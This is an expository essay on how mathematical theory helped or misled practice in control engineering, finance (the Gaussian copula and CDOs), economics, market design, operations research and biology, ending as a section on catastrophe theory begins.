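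Engineers had met the problem before Doyle explained it. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Results for the F-8C Crusader aircraft were also disappointing. As early as 1971, two critics had objected that the theory ignored the essential need for a stability margin. Margins were central to older methods of control design, but by 1975 most doctoral students in the field no longer studied those methods. Suspension bridge designers had forgotten older knowledge in a similar way, although the submarine surfaced only in simulation. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, thought LQG had had relatively little impact on practical control design, which limited the harm it could do.

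Theorists then developed robust control, in which the designer describes a set of possible machines and looks for a controller that keeps all of them stable. Suppose the real machine's response may differ from the model's by up to 20 per cent. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the rest of the loop amplifies the effect of this difference by a factor of less than 5 at every frequency. Any disturbance that goes round the loop is then multiplied by less than 0.2 × 5 = 1, so it comes back smaller. In 1981 George Zames turned this into a design method, H-infinity control, that minimises the worst amplification. The first general solution, in 1984, was very complicated. The simpler formulas that followed within a few years looked surprisingly like those of optimal control.

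According to Safonov and Fan, control theorists accepted the new approach almost immediately. It helped that one of its main promoters, Michael Athans at MIT, had also been a leading proponent of LQG and wanted to find out what was wrong with it. But the new guarantees cover only the machines in the designer's set. Doyle came to regard the idea of guaranteed margins as "a bit silly", and in 1978 he advised testing the margins of each design. Stein (2003), who had led the Honeywell group where Doyle worked as a consultant, still complained of an "increasing worship of abstract mathematical results". He worried because engineers were relying on automatic control for dangerous machines that go out of control too fast for a person to steer.

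### One number for a pool of loans

Markets, unlike bridges and submarines, can change because people have a theory of them. In the 1990s and 2000s, banks sold growing numbers of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income the bank divides among investors in layers, called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche take the first losses. Those in the top tranche lose money only if defaults have wiped out all the tranches below, so their safety depends on how likely borrowers are to default together.

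MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the usual way of calculating this to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked on it between 1987 and 1991. One way to write his model is to give each borrower a score of

√ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Z

where M stands for the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z for the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which depends on the probability of default, p. The correlation ρ is a single number between 0 and 1, and the model uses the same number for every pair of borrowers. In a very large pool of equal loans, the probability that no more than a share x of them default is

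N( [√(1 − ρ) N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)] / √ρ )

where N(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is below z, and N⁻¹ is its inverse.

David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary, extended the method around 2000 to also cover when each borrower would default. He used a copula, which combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Actuaries had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, because people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse. Li's version, which used bell curves, became known as the Gaussian copula.

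The table gives the probability, calculated with Vasicek's formula, that more than a fifth of the loans default. If defaulted loans are worth nothing, this is the probability that a tranche protected against the first 20 per cent of losses loses money.

| Each borrower's probability of default | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 17% |

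Nobody could measure ρ directly. Companies rarely default, so there was little data to estimate it from, and there was even less for securities based on mortgages. The rating agencies relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's chose 0.3 for mortgage securities of the same kind, the number it also used for companies in the same industry.

From 2003–04 banks could also work backwards from the market price of each standard tranche to the correlation that would produce it. If the model had been right, every tranche of a pool would have given the same correlation, but they never did. On many days in 2008, no correlation could reproduce the market price of the safest tranches.

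### Was it the formula or the bonuses?

Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's formula for helping to bring down the financial system and argued that people had ignored warnings about the formula because it made them so much money. Scientific American's *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street* rejects this kind of story as "overly simple".

The best evidence comes from 114 interviews with people in the market, some conducted before the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, report that four of the five mathematical modellers at banks and hedge funds who gave an opinion of the formula before the crisis were critical of it. They went on using it mainly because everyone else did. If a trader valued a ten-year deal with the standard model, the bank's accountants would let the trader book the expected profit at once, and the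 trader's bonus could depend on it. A better model would have produced hedges that looked wrong to the risk controllers and might have lost money for years.

The desks where these modellers worked lost perhaps a billion dollars each, too little to destroy a large bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs made from mortgage securities. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. The rating agencies had mostly assessed these CDOs with simpler models than Li's. They had also estimated the probability of default from records that began in the 1990s and covered almost only years of rising house prices. Those records could have made large losses look much too unlikely. In the table, at a correlation of 0.3, raising the probability of default from 2 to 10 per cent makes the large loss about 21 times as likely, while doubling the correlation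 makes it less than four times as likely.

Banks also built their products around the agencies' models. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its software, so a bank could check in advance that a CDO would get the rating it wanted. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities, usually the riskiest, that would still allow large top-rated tranches. Banks could then use up any safety margin in the ratings to get higher yields. Demand from CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of risky mortgage securities, who had examined the underlying loans carefully.

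MacKenzie and Spears conclude that the formula did harm only in combination with the way organisations used it. That seems right, because banks could have gamed almost any published model by entering the same optimistic default rates. But the choice of method may have mattered too. Goldman Sachs estimated default probabilities and correlations for these CDOs from market prices instead of historical records, and MacKenzie and Spears suspect that this helped it decide to leave the subprime market in late 2006. They could not check, because lawsuits prevented interviews with the people involved.

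## What did mathematicians bring to economics and operations research?

The modellers who disliked the Gaussian copula but kept using it worked in a field that mathematicians and physicists had been entering since the 1930s. Jan Tinbergen and Tjalling Koopmans trained as physicists before they became economists. The mathematicians Abraham Wald and John von Neumann published proofs about economic models in the 1930s. In 1944, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that established game theory.

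Debreu (1991), a mathematician who became an economist, measured the growth of mathematics in economics. The leading journals of mathematical economics printed fewer than 400 pages a year in 1943–44 and more than 5,000 in 1977. Some of that growth came from new journals and a larger profession, so his figures for a general journal, the *American Economic Review*, are better evidence. In 1940 less than 3 per cent of its refereed pages contained even simple mathematics, and in 1990 nearly 40 per cent contained more elaborate mathematics.

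### Do prices that clear every market exist?

In 1874 Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations, with one equation for each market setting demand equal to supply. He had as many equations as unknown prices, but that doesn't guarantee a solution. For example, x² = −1 is one equation with one unknown, and no real number solves it. Debreu had learned mathematics in the style of Bourbaki, a French group that derived everything from explicit axioms. He recalled in his Nobel lecture that counting equations could not satisfy someone with that training.

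Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that an equilibrium exists under stated assumptions. In this equilibrium, all consumers buy what they like best out of what they can afford, and all firms make the largest profit they can at the going prices. Demand for each good is no greater than its supply, and any good left over has a price of zero.

The idea is easiest to see with two goods, bread and wine. Let p be the price of a loaf divided by the combined price of a loaf and a bottle, so that p lies between 0 and 1. People want more bread than there is when p is near 0, and less when p is near 1. If demand changes without jumps, it must equal supply at some p in between. With many goods, mathematicians need a fixed-point theorem. Suppose a continuous rule moves each point of a suitable region to a point in the same region. The theorem guarantees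 that at least one point stays where it was. If the rule raises the prices of scarce goods, any prices it leaves unchanged are an equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu's own proof treated the economy as a kind of game and used a method close to the one John Nash had applied to games in 1950.

The proof needs strong idealisations. It excludes industries in which doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because a firm there might jump from making nothing to making a great deal. The paper's first theorem also assumes that everyone has some of every good to sell, which Arrow and Debreu called "clearly unrealistic". The second requires only that everyone can supply some useful kind of labour. Neither theorem shows that there is only one equilibrium, or that a market would reach one.

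### Why the theory predicts so little

Economists hoped to fill those gaps. Each consumer in the theory chooses consistently, so it seemed reasonable that total demand would behave well too. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that it need not. Write zᵢ for the excess of demand over supply for good i, and pᵢ for its price. The theory implies that each zᵢ changes without jumps, that it depends only on relative prices, and that

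p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ = 0

because what people buy must cost what they earn from selling. It implies almost nothing else. Take any pattern of total demand that meets these conditions. As long as no price is close to zero, a mathematician can invent perfectly rational consumers, no more of them than there are goods, whose demands add up to that pattern.

This happens because prices affect incomes. When the price of bread rises, most people buy less of it, but those who own a lot of bread are now richer and may want more. In one textbook example, one person owns 2 units of the first good and about 0.77 of the second, and the other owns about 0.77 of the first and 2 of the second. Each spends any extra income on the good they already have more of. For suitable tastes, the market clears at three relative prices, with the first good costing half as much as the second, the same, or twice as much.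 If a shortage of a good raises its price, the equilibrium with equal prices is unstable, and a small disturbance sends the market to one of the other two. Someone who knew only that both people were rational could not predict the price, or even whether a tax would raise it.

Ackerman's *Still Dead After All These Years* (1999) describes how later work ruled out the obvious ways around the problem. Herbert Scarf had already constructed an economy of three people and three goods in which prices never settle. In 1986, Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that almost any price movements are possible even if all consumers have identical tastes and nearly equal incomes.

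These results show what is possible but not how likely it is. Some theorists tried to prove that the variety of real consumers makes total demand well behaved, but according to Ackerman they still needed arbitrary assumptions. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin found that the theory does rule out some observations if economists know each person's income as well as prices and totals. The theory can therefore be tested, but testing it takes information that economists seldom have about a whole economy.

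### Clear concepts and "mathiness"

Debreu defended mathematical economics on grounds other than prediction. He argued that when a theory states its assumptions explicitly, it is obvious when someone applies it beyond them. He also pointed to uses that nobody had planned. In 1953 Kenneth Arrow treated a good delivered only if some event occurs as a separate commodity. An umbrella delivered if it rains and one delivered if it stays dry are then two goods with two prices, so the existing theorems cover uncertainty with no new proof. The idea influenced the theory of financial markets. The proofs that equilibria exist also led to methods for computing them, which economists now use to study trade and environmental policy.

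Ackerman's evidence counts against the claim about boundaries, because people ignored the theory's assumptions even after they were stated. Economists often say that a government can redistribute wealth and then let markets find an efficient outcome. That requires the market to reach the intended equilibrium and stay there, which does not follow from the theory.

Debreu himself conceded that economics lacked the experiments that keep theoretical physics in check, and that the people who decided on jobs and publications had absorbed the values of mathematics. A paper's economic content was therefore always in danger of becoming secondary, he said. He also acknowledged that most economists could no longer read the most mathematical work, so they left specialists to judge it.

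Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, argued that some specialists had stopped checking whether their words matched their symbols and whether their theory matched the data. He used "mathiness" for work that looks like mathematical theory but leaves either connection loose. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, "capital" is a variable in the equations and also means machines and buildings that statisticians can count. In a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, by contrast, production depends on "location", which has no unit and which nobody could observe.

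Another of his examples is a paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, which treats two models as observationally equivalent although one of them grows only after new knowledge arrives, at a very low rate. A simplified formula for growth in that model shows the problem:

g = γ(1 − e^(−βt))

Here t is time in years, β the rate at which knowledge arrives and γ the long-run growth rate. If γ is 2 per cent and β is 1 in 10,000 a year, growth eventually reaches 2 per cent but is only 0.02 per cent after a century, so anyone who measured it could easily tell the two models apart. Romer says that he and others told Lucas and Moll about this before publication, and that the claim appeared in print anyway.

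Romer is not against mathematics, and worries in a post about the paper that mathiness will discredit the real theory it imitates. Romer calls mathiness a symptom of academic factions that no longer try to agree. But it is easy to make the same charge against the critics. Romer drew on work by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith to criticise how Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman had presented a formula. A reply, Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, accused Krusell and Smith of mathiness instead.

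### Matching doctors with hospitals

Economists sometimes get to write the rules of a single market, though nobody can rebuild a national economy to suit a theorem. The best-known case is the clearinghouse that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Doctors and hospitals each submit a ranked list, as in this example with three applicants and one post at each hospital.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
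|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Lake | Hill |
| Cal | Lake | Hill | City |
| City hospital | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| Lake hospital | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| Hill hospital | Ben | Cal | Ana |

Suppose the clearinghouse sends Ana to Lake, Ben to City and Cal to Hill. Ana prefers City to Lake, and City prefers Ana to Ben, so Ana and City have a reason to make their own deal. A matching is stable if no applicant and hospital prefer each other to their assigned matches.

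In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that always finds a stable matching. Suppose Ana and Ben apply to City, and Cal applies to Lake. City keeps Ana's application for now and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to Lake, which prefers him to Cal and drops Cal. Cal applies to Hill, and everyone has a place. Ben would still rather be at City, but City rejected him for someone it prefers. The same reasoning applies whatever preferences the two sides list.

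If the hospitals make the offers instead, each hospital gets its first choice. Ana goes to Lake, Ben to Hill and Cal to City. This matching is also stable, but it is worse for all three applicants. Ana can then gain by listing only City. She turns Lake down, so Lake makes an offer to Ben, who leaves Hill. Hill then makes an offer to Cal, who leaves City, and City makes an offer to Ana. When the applicants apply to the hospitals, no applicant can gain by submitting a false list.

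The medical profession had found such a procedure without this theory. By the 1940s hospitals were competing so hard that they hired students two years before graduation. In 1951, after several failed reforms, the profession set up a clearinghouse whose procedure was equivalent to the version in which hospitals make the offers. Roth discovered the equivalence in 1984, when the clearinghouse had been working for over thirty years (Roth 2002, *The Economist as Engineer*).

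The theory did help explain why some clearinghouses lasted. In Britain, two regional schemes for new doctors produced stable matchings, and both survived. Of six that did not, four failed. The regions also differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth tested the procedures in a laboratory. Twelve people at a time played firms and workers, and paid a penalty if they agreed on a match early. Participants made fewer early deals after some practice with the stable procedure from Edinburgh, but not with the procedure that had failed in Newcastle.

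In the mid-1990s American medical students began to suspect that their clearinghouse favoured hospitals, and its board asked Roth to design a new procedure. By then about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants were in couples who wanted jobs near each other, and none of the reassuring theorems held. Suppose a couple, Dee and Eli, will accept only a post at City hospital for Dee together with one at Lake hospital for Eli. City prefers Dee to a third applicant, Fay, but Lake prefers Fay to Eli. If the couple has both posts, Lake will replace Eli with Fay. Dee then leaves City, and Fay moves there because she likes it better. Lake is now empty and City still prefers Dee, so the couple comes back, and no matching is stable.

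The theorists could not say how often this would happen, so they tested their new procedure on lists submitted in earlier years. It starts with proposals from applicants and repairs instabilities as they arise. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) reports that the procedure reached a stable matching every time. Having applicants propose instead of hospitals would have changed the jobs of only 14 to 21 people a year.

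That might have meant only that applicants had already learned to game their lists. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated simple markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. In a market with 500 employers and 500 applicants, where applicants could rank every employer, more than 90 per cent of applicants got different jobs depending on which side made the offers. When each applicant ranked only a few employers, as real doctors do because interviews take time, that share shrank as the market grew. The finding also calmed the dispute, since hospitals had little to lose from the new procedure. The clearinghouse first used it in March 1998.

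### Selling the airwaves

In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had been giving away radio licences by lottery, to auction them. This was difficult because some licences are worth more together. Suppose a company values two licences at $100 million each if it gets both, but either one alone at $50 million. If it pays $80 million for the first and then loses the second, it has overpaid by $30 million.

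Several game theorists proposed auctioning all the licences at the same time and keeping every licence open until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. Bidders could then see what a whole set would cost and change their plans. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson added a rule that bidders who did not stay active could bid on fewer licences later, so nobody could just wait and watch the others. The FCC held the first auction in July 1994 and raised many billions of dollars over the next few years.

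Bidders found weaknesses that the designers had missed. Some threatened rivals by using the last three digits of their bids to identify a licence, until the FCC allowed only preset amounts. In one auction, the FCC let winners pay in instalments, and all the major bidders defaulted.

The FCC also considered bids for whole packages of licences, which would remove the risk of winning only part of a set. But packages may favour large companies. If a national company bids $100 million for two regions, and two local firms value their own regions at $60 million each, the local firms should win. But each hopes the other will pay more, and if both stop at $45 million, they lose. Nobody could tell from theory how serious this problem would be. In laboratory experiments, package bidding stayed efficient as licences became more valuable together, while the original design did worse. However, the package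 auctions took many more rounds. As a compromise, the FCC let each bidder define up to twelve packages.

*Fortune* called the first auction the most dramatic example of game theory's new power. *Auction Theory and Engineering Economic* considers such headlines hyperbolic and asks what theory contributed. Roth gives much of the credit for the detailed rules to months of work by the FCC's staff. Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah have argued that the telephone companies shaped the design through the theorists they hired. Milgrom and Wilson made their proposal on behalf of Pacific Bell, which wanted licences. The revenue doesn't settle the argument, because the aim was to give licences to those who valued them most, and nobody can observe those values directly.

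### How large should a convoy be?

Operations research began around the Second World War, when scientists studied how armed forces used their equipment as well as the equipment itself. The physicist Patrick Blackett, one of its leaders in Britain, was studying how well escorts protected merchant ships from German submarines when he noticed in the records that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. According to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, another analyst worked out the reason only later.

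*The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) sets out the argument for large convoys. Suppose 64 ships sail in one convoy with 16 escorts, instead of in four convoys of 16 ships with 4 escorts each. The large convoy covers four times the area of a small one but has only twice the perimeter, so each escort has half the distance to guard. A submarine is then about half as likely to get through, and one that does sinks about as many ships as it would in a small convoy.

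One large convoy is also harder to find than four small ones. A US Navy report, *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, estimated that the range at which submarines detect a convoy grows roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. By that rule, submarines would find the large convoy about 40 per cent as often as the four small ones combined. Together the two effects would cut losses by about 80 per cent.

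The report also gives figures for attacks by groups of submarines in the North Atlantic in 1941–42. The table leaves out the smallest convoy size, which had only one attack, and adds the share of ships lost.

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Average escorts | Ships sunk per attack | Share of convoy sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16% |
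| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 or more | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14% |

With only 41 attacks these numbers are rough, but sinkings clearly did not rise in proportion to the size of the convoy. Large convoys had hardly any more escorts than small ones, so the numbers don't test the argument about the perimeter, but if anything the lack of extra escorts makes the case for large convoys stronger.

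The argument assumes that submarine captains slip inside a convoy and sink ships one at a time. In two wartime studies, the Royal Navy's analysts considered what would happen if submarines stayed outside and fired salvos of long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships. A large, dense convoy would then be an easier target. Lloyd and colleagues simulated such attacks and also found that they would have sunk many more ships. The German navy never adopted the tactic. It had no comparable research group, and it rewarded captains for individual kills.

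### Ackoff's complaint

After the war, operations research moved into companies and universities and developed a large body of mathematics. Russell Ackoff, one of its American pioneers, thought this had ruined the field. In a 1972 address quoted by INFORMS (2009), the field's professional society, he said that his colleagues reduced "messes" to problems and problems to models, then spoiled the models with too much mathematics. He used "mess" to mean a set of changing problems that affect one another, which is what managers face.

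Ackoff (1979), in *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, blamed academic work for breaking up the field's mixture of disciplines and pushing practitioners aside. He also attacked the field's reliance on optimisation and its assumed objectivity. Niiniluoto (1984), in *Paradigms and problem-solving in operations research*, quotes his verdict that American operations research was "dead even though it has yet to be buried". Ackoff wanted to rethink the field completely, including how universities taught it.

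Many colleagues accepted part of the complaint. *Changing the Future of Operations Research* (1979) warned that the field might lose its identity and be absorbed into other fields. Practitioners were then arguing over whether queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, was useful. *The Last Mohicans of OR* called queueing theory a scapegoat and said the real issue was whether operations research as a whole was still useful. Sims (1981) tried to follow Ackoff's advice with clients and described the obstacles in *The Practice of OR*.

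Operations research survived, and some of its most mathematical methods proved very useful. Airlines, for example, use optimisation to schedule crews. But an airline sets its own timetable and knows what each flight costs, so a mathematical model fits its problem much better than it fits most of the messes Ackoff had in mind.

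## Which mathematics helped biology, and which did biologists ignore?

Ackoff wanted theorists to start from the messes that managers face. Nicolas Rashevsky, a theoretical physicist from Ukraine who turned to biology in the late 1920s, wanted to start from oversimplified cells, even ones with no counterpart in nature, and add the complications later. He thought anyone who began with real cells in all their complexity would fail. Physicists often start from simplified cases, and so did the economists who proved that market equilibria exist. But physicists also test what they derive, and biologists complained that Rashevsky seldom did.

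### A cell as a drop of liquid

*Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004) traces Rashevsky's interest in cells to his work on tiny droplets at the Westinghouse electrical company. The droplets split when they grow large enough, and he wondered whether cells divide for the same reason. A biologist he met socially told him that nobody knew how cells divide and nobody could know, because this was biology.

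Rashevsky took this as a challenge. He imagined a cell as a spherical drop of radius r that absorbs food through its surface and uses it up throughout its volume. If the concentration of food is n₀ outside and n inside, the drop absorbs 4πr²h(n₀ − n) each second and uses up (4/3)πr³qn, where h and q are constants. When the two balance,

n = n₀ / (1 + qr/3h)

so a bigger drop has less food inside. At a radius of 3h/q, the concentration inside is half that outside. By adding surface tension and further assumptions, he tried to calculate the size at which a growing cell would divide.

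The physiologist Ralph Lillie also made the comparison with a drop, but he tested it by putting sea urchin eggs in diluted seawater and counting how many burst at different stages. Rashevsky's papers on cell division did not discuss any particular cells.

In 1933 he published a theory of nerves. He assumed that an electric current I changes the amounts of two substances, an exciting one, e, and an inhibiting one, i:

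de/dt = KI − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = MI − m(i − i₀)

Here e₀ and i₀ are the amounts at rest, and K, k, M and m are constants. The nerve fires when e exceeds i. For a short current i hardly changes, and the current has to last for

t = (1/k) ln[I/(I − I₀)]

where I₀ is the weakest current that could ever work. A current of twice I₀ must flow for 0.69/k, and one only 10 per cent above I₀ for 2.4/k. Physiologists had measured curves of roughly this shape. But Henry Blair had published the same equation a year earlier, from a theory with only one substance, so the curve was no evidence that the second substance existed.

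At a meeting in 1936, the physiologist Harry Grundfest objected that one of Rashevsky's constants would vary with the stimulus and the experimental set-up. The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang reviewed some of the papers on cells for the Rockefeller Foundation, which was paying for the work. He noticed that when an argument could go several ways, Rashevsky increasingly chose the one with the simplest mathematics. Rashevsky answered such critics by saying that his field's interest lay partly in its "internal logical consistency and beauty".

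Rashevsky moved between subjects too quickly to derive results that biologists could look for. Between 1939 and 1945 he published on cancer, the locomotion of snakes, the sizes of cities and much else. Biologists did not ignore him simply because his work was mathematical or idealised. Physiology journals were full of calculus, and Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright assumed large populations that mate at random, which is hardly realistic, but they derived changes in gene frequency that naturalists could look for.

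The foundation stopped funding him in 1952, and within a few years his group at the University of Chicago had shrunk from seven full-time members to three. The reasons were political as well as scientific, because two of his staff had refused to answer questions about communism and he had stood by them.

Rashevsky left a journal, which still exists as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, and several distinguished students. A teenage logician in his group, Walter Pitts, worked with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch on a theory that treats a neuron as either firing or silent. In this theory, a neuron that needs two inputs at once to fire computes "and", and one that needs only one computes "or". Rashevsky's own equations were continuous, but he published their paper in his journal in 1943, and it became a starting point for artificial neural networks. He therefore influenced science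 mainly by giving theorists a place to publish, rather than through his own theories of cells and nerves.

### Luria and Delbrück's jackpots

Max Delbrück was also a theoretical physicist who moved into biology with Rockefeller money. Unlike Rashevsky, he worked with an experimenter, Salvador Luria, on a question that bacteriologists were already asking. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few survive, and their descendants resist the virus. Either the virus made the survivors resistant, or they had mutated before they met it. Nobody could watch the change happen, but Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to tell which explanation was right.

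Suppose a culture grows from one bacterium to 1,024 in ten doublings. A mutation in one of the first two daughter cells leaves 512 resistant cells at the end, while a mutation in the last generation leaves one. Early mutations are rare, because there are few cells to mutate, but they produce jackpots. If each new cell has a 1 in 10,240 chance of mutating, the average is one resistant cell per culture. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is about

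(2 × 512² + 4 × 256² + … + 1,024 × 1²) / 10,240 ≈ 102

If the virus causes the resistance instead, and each of the 1,024 cells has a 1 in 1,024 chance of becoming resistant, the average is still one resistant cell per culture, but the variance is also about one. About 37 per cent of cultures then have no resistant cells, compared with about 82 per cent if the cells mutate beforehand.

Luria and Delbrück first took ten samples from one large culture to see how much scatter their counting method produced. In three such experiments, the variances in the number of resistant bacteria were 15, 27 and 3.8, about what chance alone would give. Among small cultures grown separately, the variance ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. Many of these cultures had no resistant bacteria and a few had hundreds, so the mutations must have occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

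They were wise to claim this only for the bacterium and virus they had used. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that about half of bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which can make them resistant after they meet a virus. The strain in the experiment happened to have no working version. In 2017 Caroline Holmes and colleagues reanalysed the 1943 experiment and found that its data rule out resistance caused by the virus alone, but not a mixture of the two mechanisms.

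Biologists still use the method to measure mutation rates. In *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages*, researchers put bacteria and virus into 90 small wells and count the wells where every bacterium dies. If every bacterium dies in 45 wells and each well started with 100,000 bacteria, the frequency of resistant mutants is −ln(45/90)/100,000, or about 7 in a million.

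### Measuring the terms before solving the equation

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, physiologists at Cambridge, worked on the same problem as Rashevsky's nerve theory, but they started with measurements. Some squid have a nerve fibre roughly half a millimetre or more across, wide enough to take a wire down the middle. In 1949 Hodgkin and Huxley used a feedback circuit to hold the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value, and recorded the current this required. By replacing sodium in the surrounding seawater, they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current, whereas Rashevsky had never identified the two substances in his theory.

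Their equation of 1952 is

C dV/dt = I − 120m³h(V − E₁) − 36n⁴(V − E₂) − 0.3(V − E₃)

V is the voltage, C the membrane's capacity to store charge and I the applied current. The next three terms are the currents of sodium, of potassium and of a small leak, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the voltages at which each stops flowing. The numbers are the membrane's greatest conductance for each current. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley estimated these rates from their recordings. At rest n is about 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and the membrane lets through very little potassium. A rise in voltage quickly increases m, sodium rushes in, and the voltage rises further. Then h falls and n grows, which ends the impulse.

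Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the third and fourth powers in their equation to fit the curves, so a good fit proved little. The speed of a nerve impulse was a proper test, because the experiments behind the equation had held the voltage the same along the whole fibre, so no impulse could travel. To calculate the speed, Huxley had to guess it and work through the equation step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity and he had to try again. Cambridge's computer was out of action, so he spent weeks doing this on a hand-cranked calculator. He got 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

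Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations for the nerve impulse was not evidence for any particular mechanism in the membrane. Biologists later found the channels that let the ions through. Potassium channels have four similar parts, which is consistent with the fourth power in the potassium equation. Other nerve cells have other channels, so modellers keep the form of the equations and measure the terms again.

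### Why kill the adult mosquitoes?

Ronald Ross wanted to use mathematics to help stop malaria. In 1897, as a British military doctor in India, he had shown that mosquitoes transmit the disease. A few years later, a large trial at Mian Mir tried to control malaria by killing mosquito larvae in the water, and failed. As Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012) recount in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, Ross replied in 1904 by calculating how far adult mosquitoes wander. If the cleared area was too small, mosquitoes would fly in from outside it, so the trial couldn't show that killing larvae was useless.

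In 1908 he went further and showed that malaria dies out if the number of mosquitoes per person stays below a critical value, even if many mosquitoes remain. George Macdonald, who directed the Ross Institute in London, put this into its familiar form in the 1950s. The average number of people who catch malaria from one infected person, when nobody else has it, is

R₀ = ma²bcpᵛ / rg

The disease can persist only if R₀ is above 1. An infected person recovers at a rate r, and so stays infected for 1/r days on average. There are m mosquitoes per person, and each bites a times a day. A share c of those that bite the infected person pick up the parasite. The parasite needs v days to mature, and a mosquito survives each day with probability p, so a share pᵛ of the infected mosquitoes live long enough to pass it on. These survivors live another 1/g days on average, where g is their death rate, and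 a share b of their bites infects someone.

A hypothetical village has five mosquitoes per person, and each mosquito bites a human every fourth day. Infections last 100 days, mosquitoes have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day, b is 0.5, c is 0.2 and v is 10 days.

| Change | R₀ |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| Half as many mosquitoes | 5.2 |
| Adults die at twice the rate, but their number stays the same | 1.8 |
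| Adults die at twice the rate, and their number halves as a result | 0.9 |

Survival matters so much because few mosquitoes live long enough to transmit malaria, and killing adults mainly removes the old ones. To get below 1 by killing larvae, the village would have to remove more than 90 per cent of its mosquitoes. Halving them would eventually lower the share of infected people only from 86 to 74 per cent in the same model. An official who saw so little change might well conclude that mosquitoes weren't the problem.

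The insecticide DDT suited this theory well. Workers sprayed it on indoor walls, where many mosquitoes rest after a meal, and it went on killing them for months. The first spraying programmes had succeeded before Macdonald explained why, so his theory can only partly explain the choice of DDT. But the World Health Organization's eradication campaign, which ran from 1955 to 1969, focused on adult mosquito survival partly because of his models, according to *The unexpected importance of mosquito oviposition behaviour for malaria*. Macdonald also helped write the campaign's technical plans, including how long spraying should last.

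Of 143 countries that had malaria in 1950, 37 were free of it by 1978, most of them in Europe and the Americas. India's cases fell from an estimated 75 million a year to about 100,000 in the mid-1960s, but were back above 6 million in 1976. Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases in 1963, stopped most of its spraying, and had an epidemic of about half a million cases at the end of the decade. Macdonald's formula makes such a return unsurprising, because R₀ goes back to its old value once spraying stops, and a few remaining or imported infections are then enough to spread the disease again.

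Some of the failure had causes that were not in the model. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, some species rested outdoors and never touched a sprayed wall, and governments lost interest in paying. The campaign also left out most of tropical Africa, where transmission was heaviest. In the 1970s, a project in the Garki district of northern Nigeria sprayed houses with a different insecticide. The spraying cut the mosquitoes' capacity to transmit malaria by about 90 per cent, but the share of people infected fell by only about a quarter, which is roughly what one should expect with an R₀ far above 10.

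The emphasis on adult mosquitoes continued after the campaign. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that control measures had prevented 663 million malaria cases in Africa since 2000, and that insecticide-treated bed nets accounted for 68 per cent of them. These nets kill adult mosquitoes as well as blocking bites.

### The dog that suddenly attacks

In the 1970s some mathematicians hoped to explain living things without measuring so many rates. The French mathematician René Thom wanted to know how smooth changes in an embryo can produce sharply different tissues. He studied systems that settle where some quantity, such as energy, is lowest nearby. If at most four outside conditions control such a system, its sudden jumps typically take one of seven basic forms. Thom's 1972 book made this result the centre of what became catastrophe theory.

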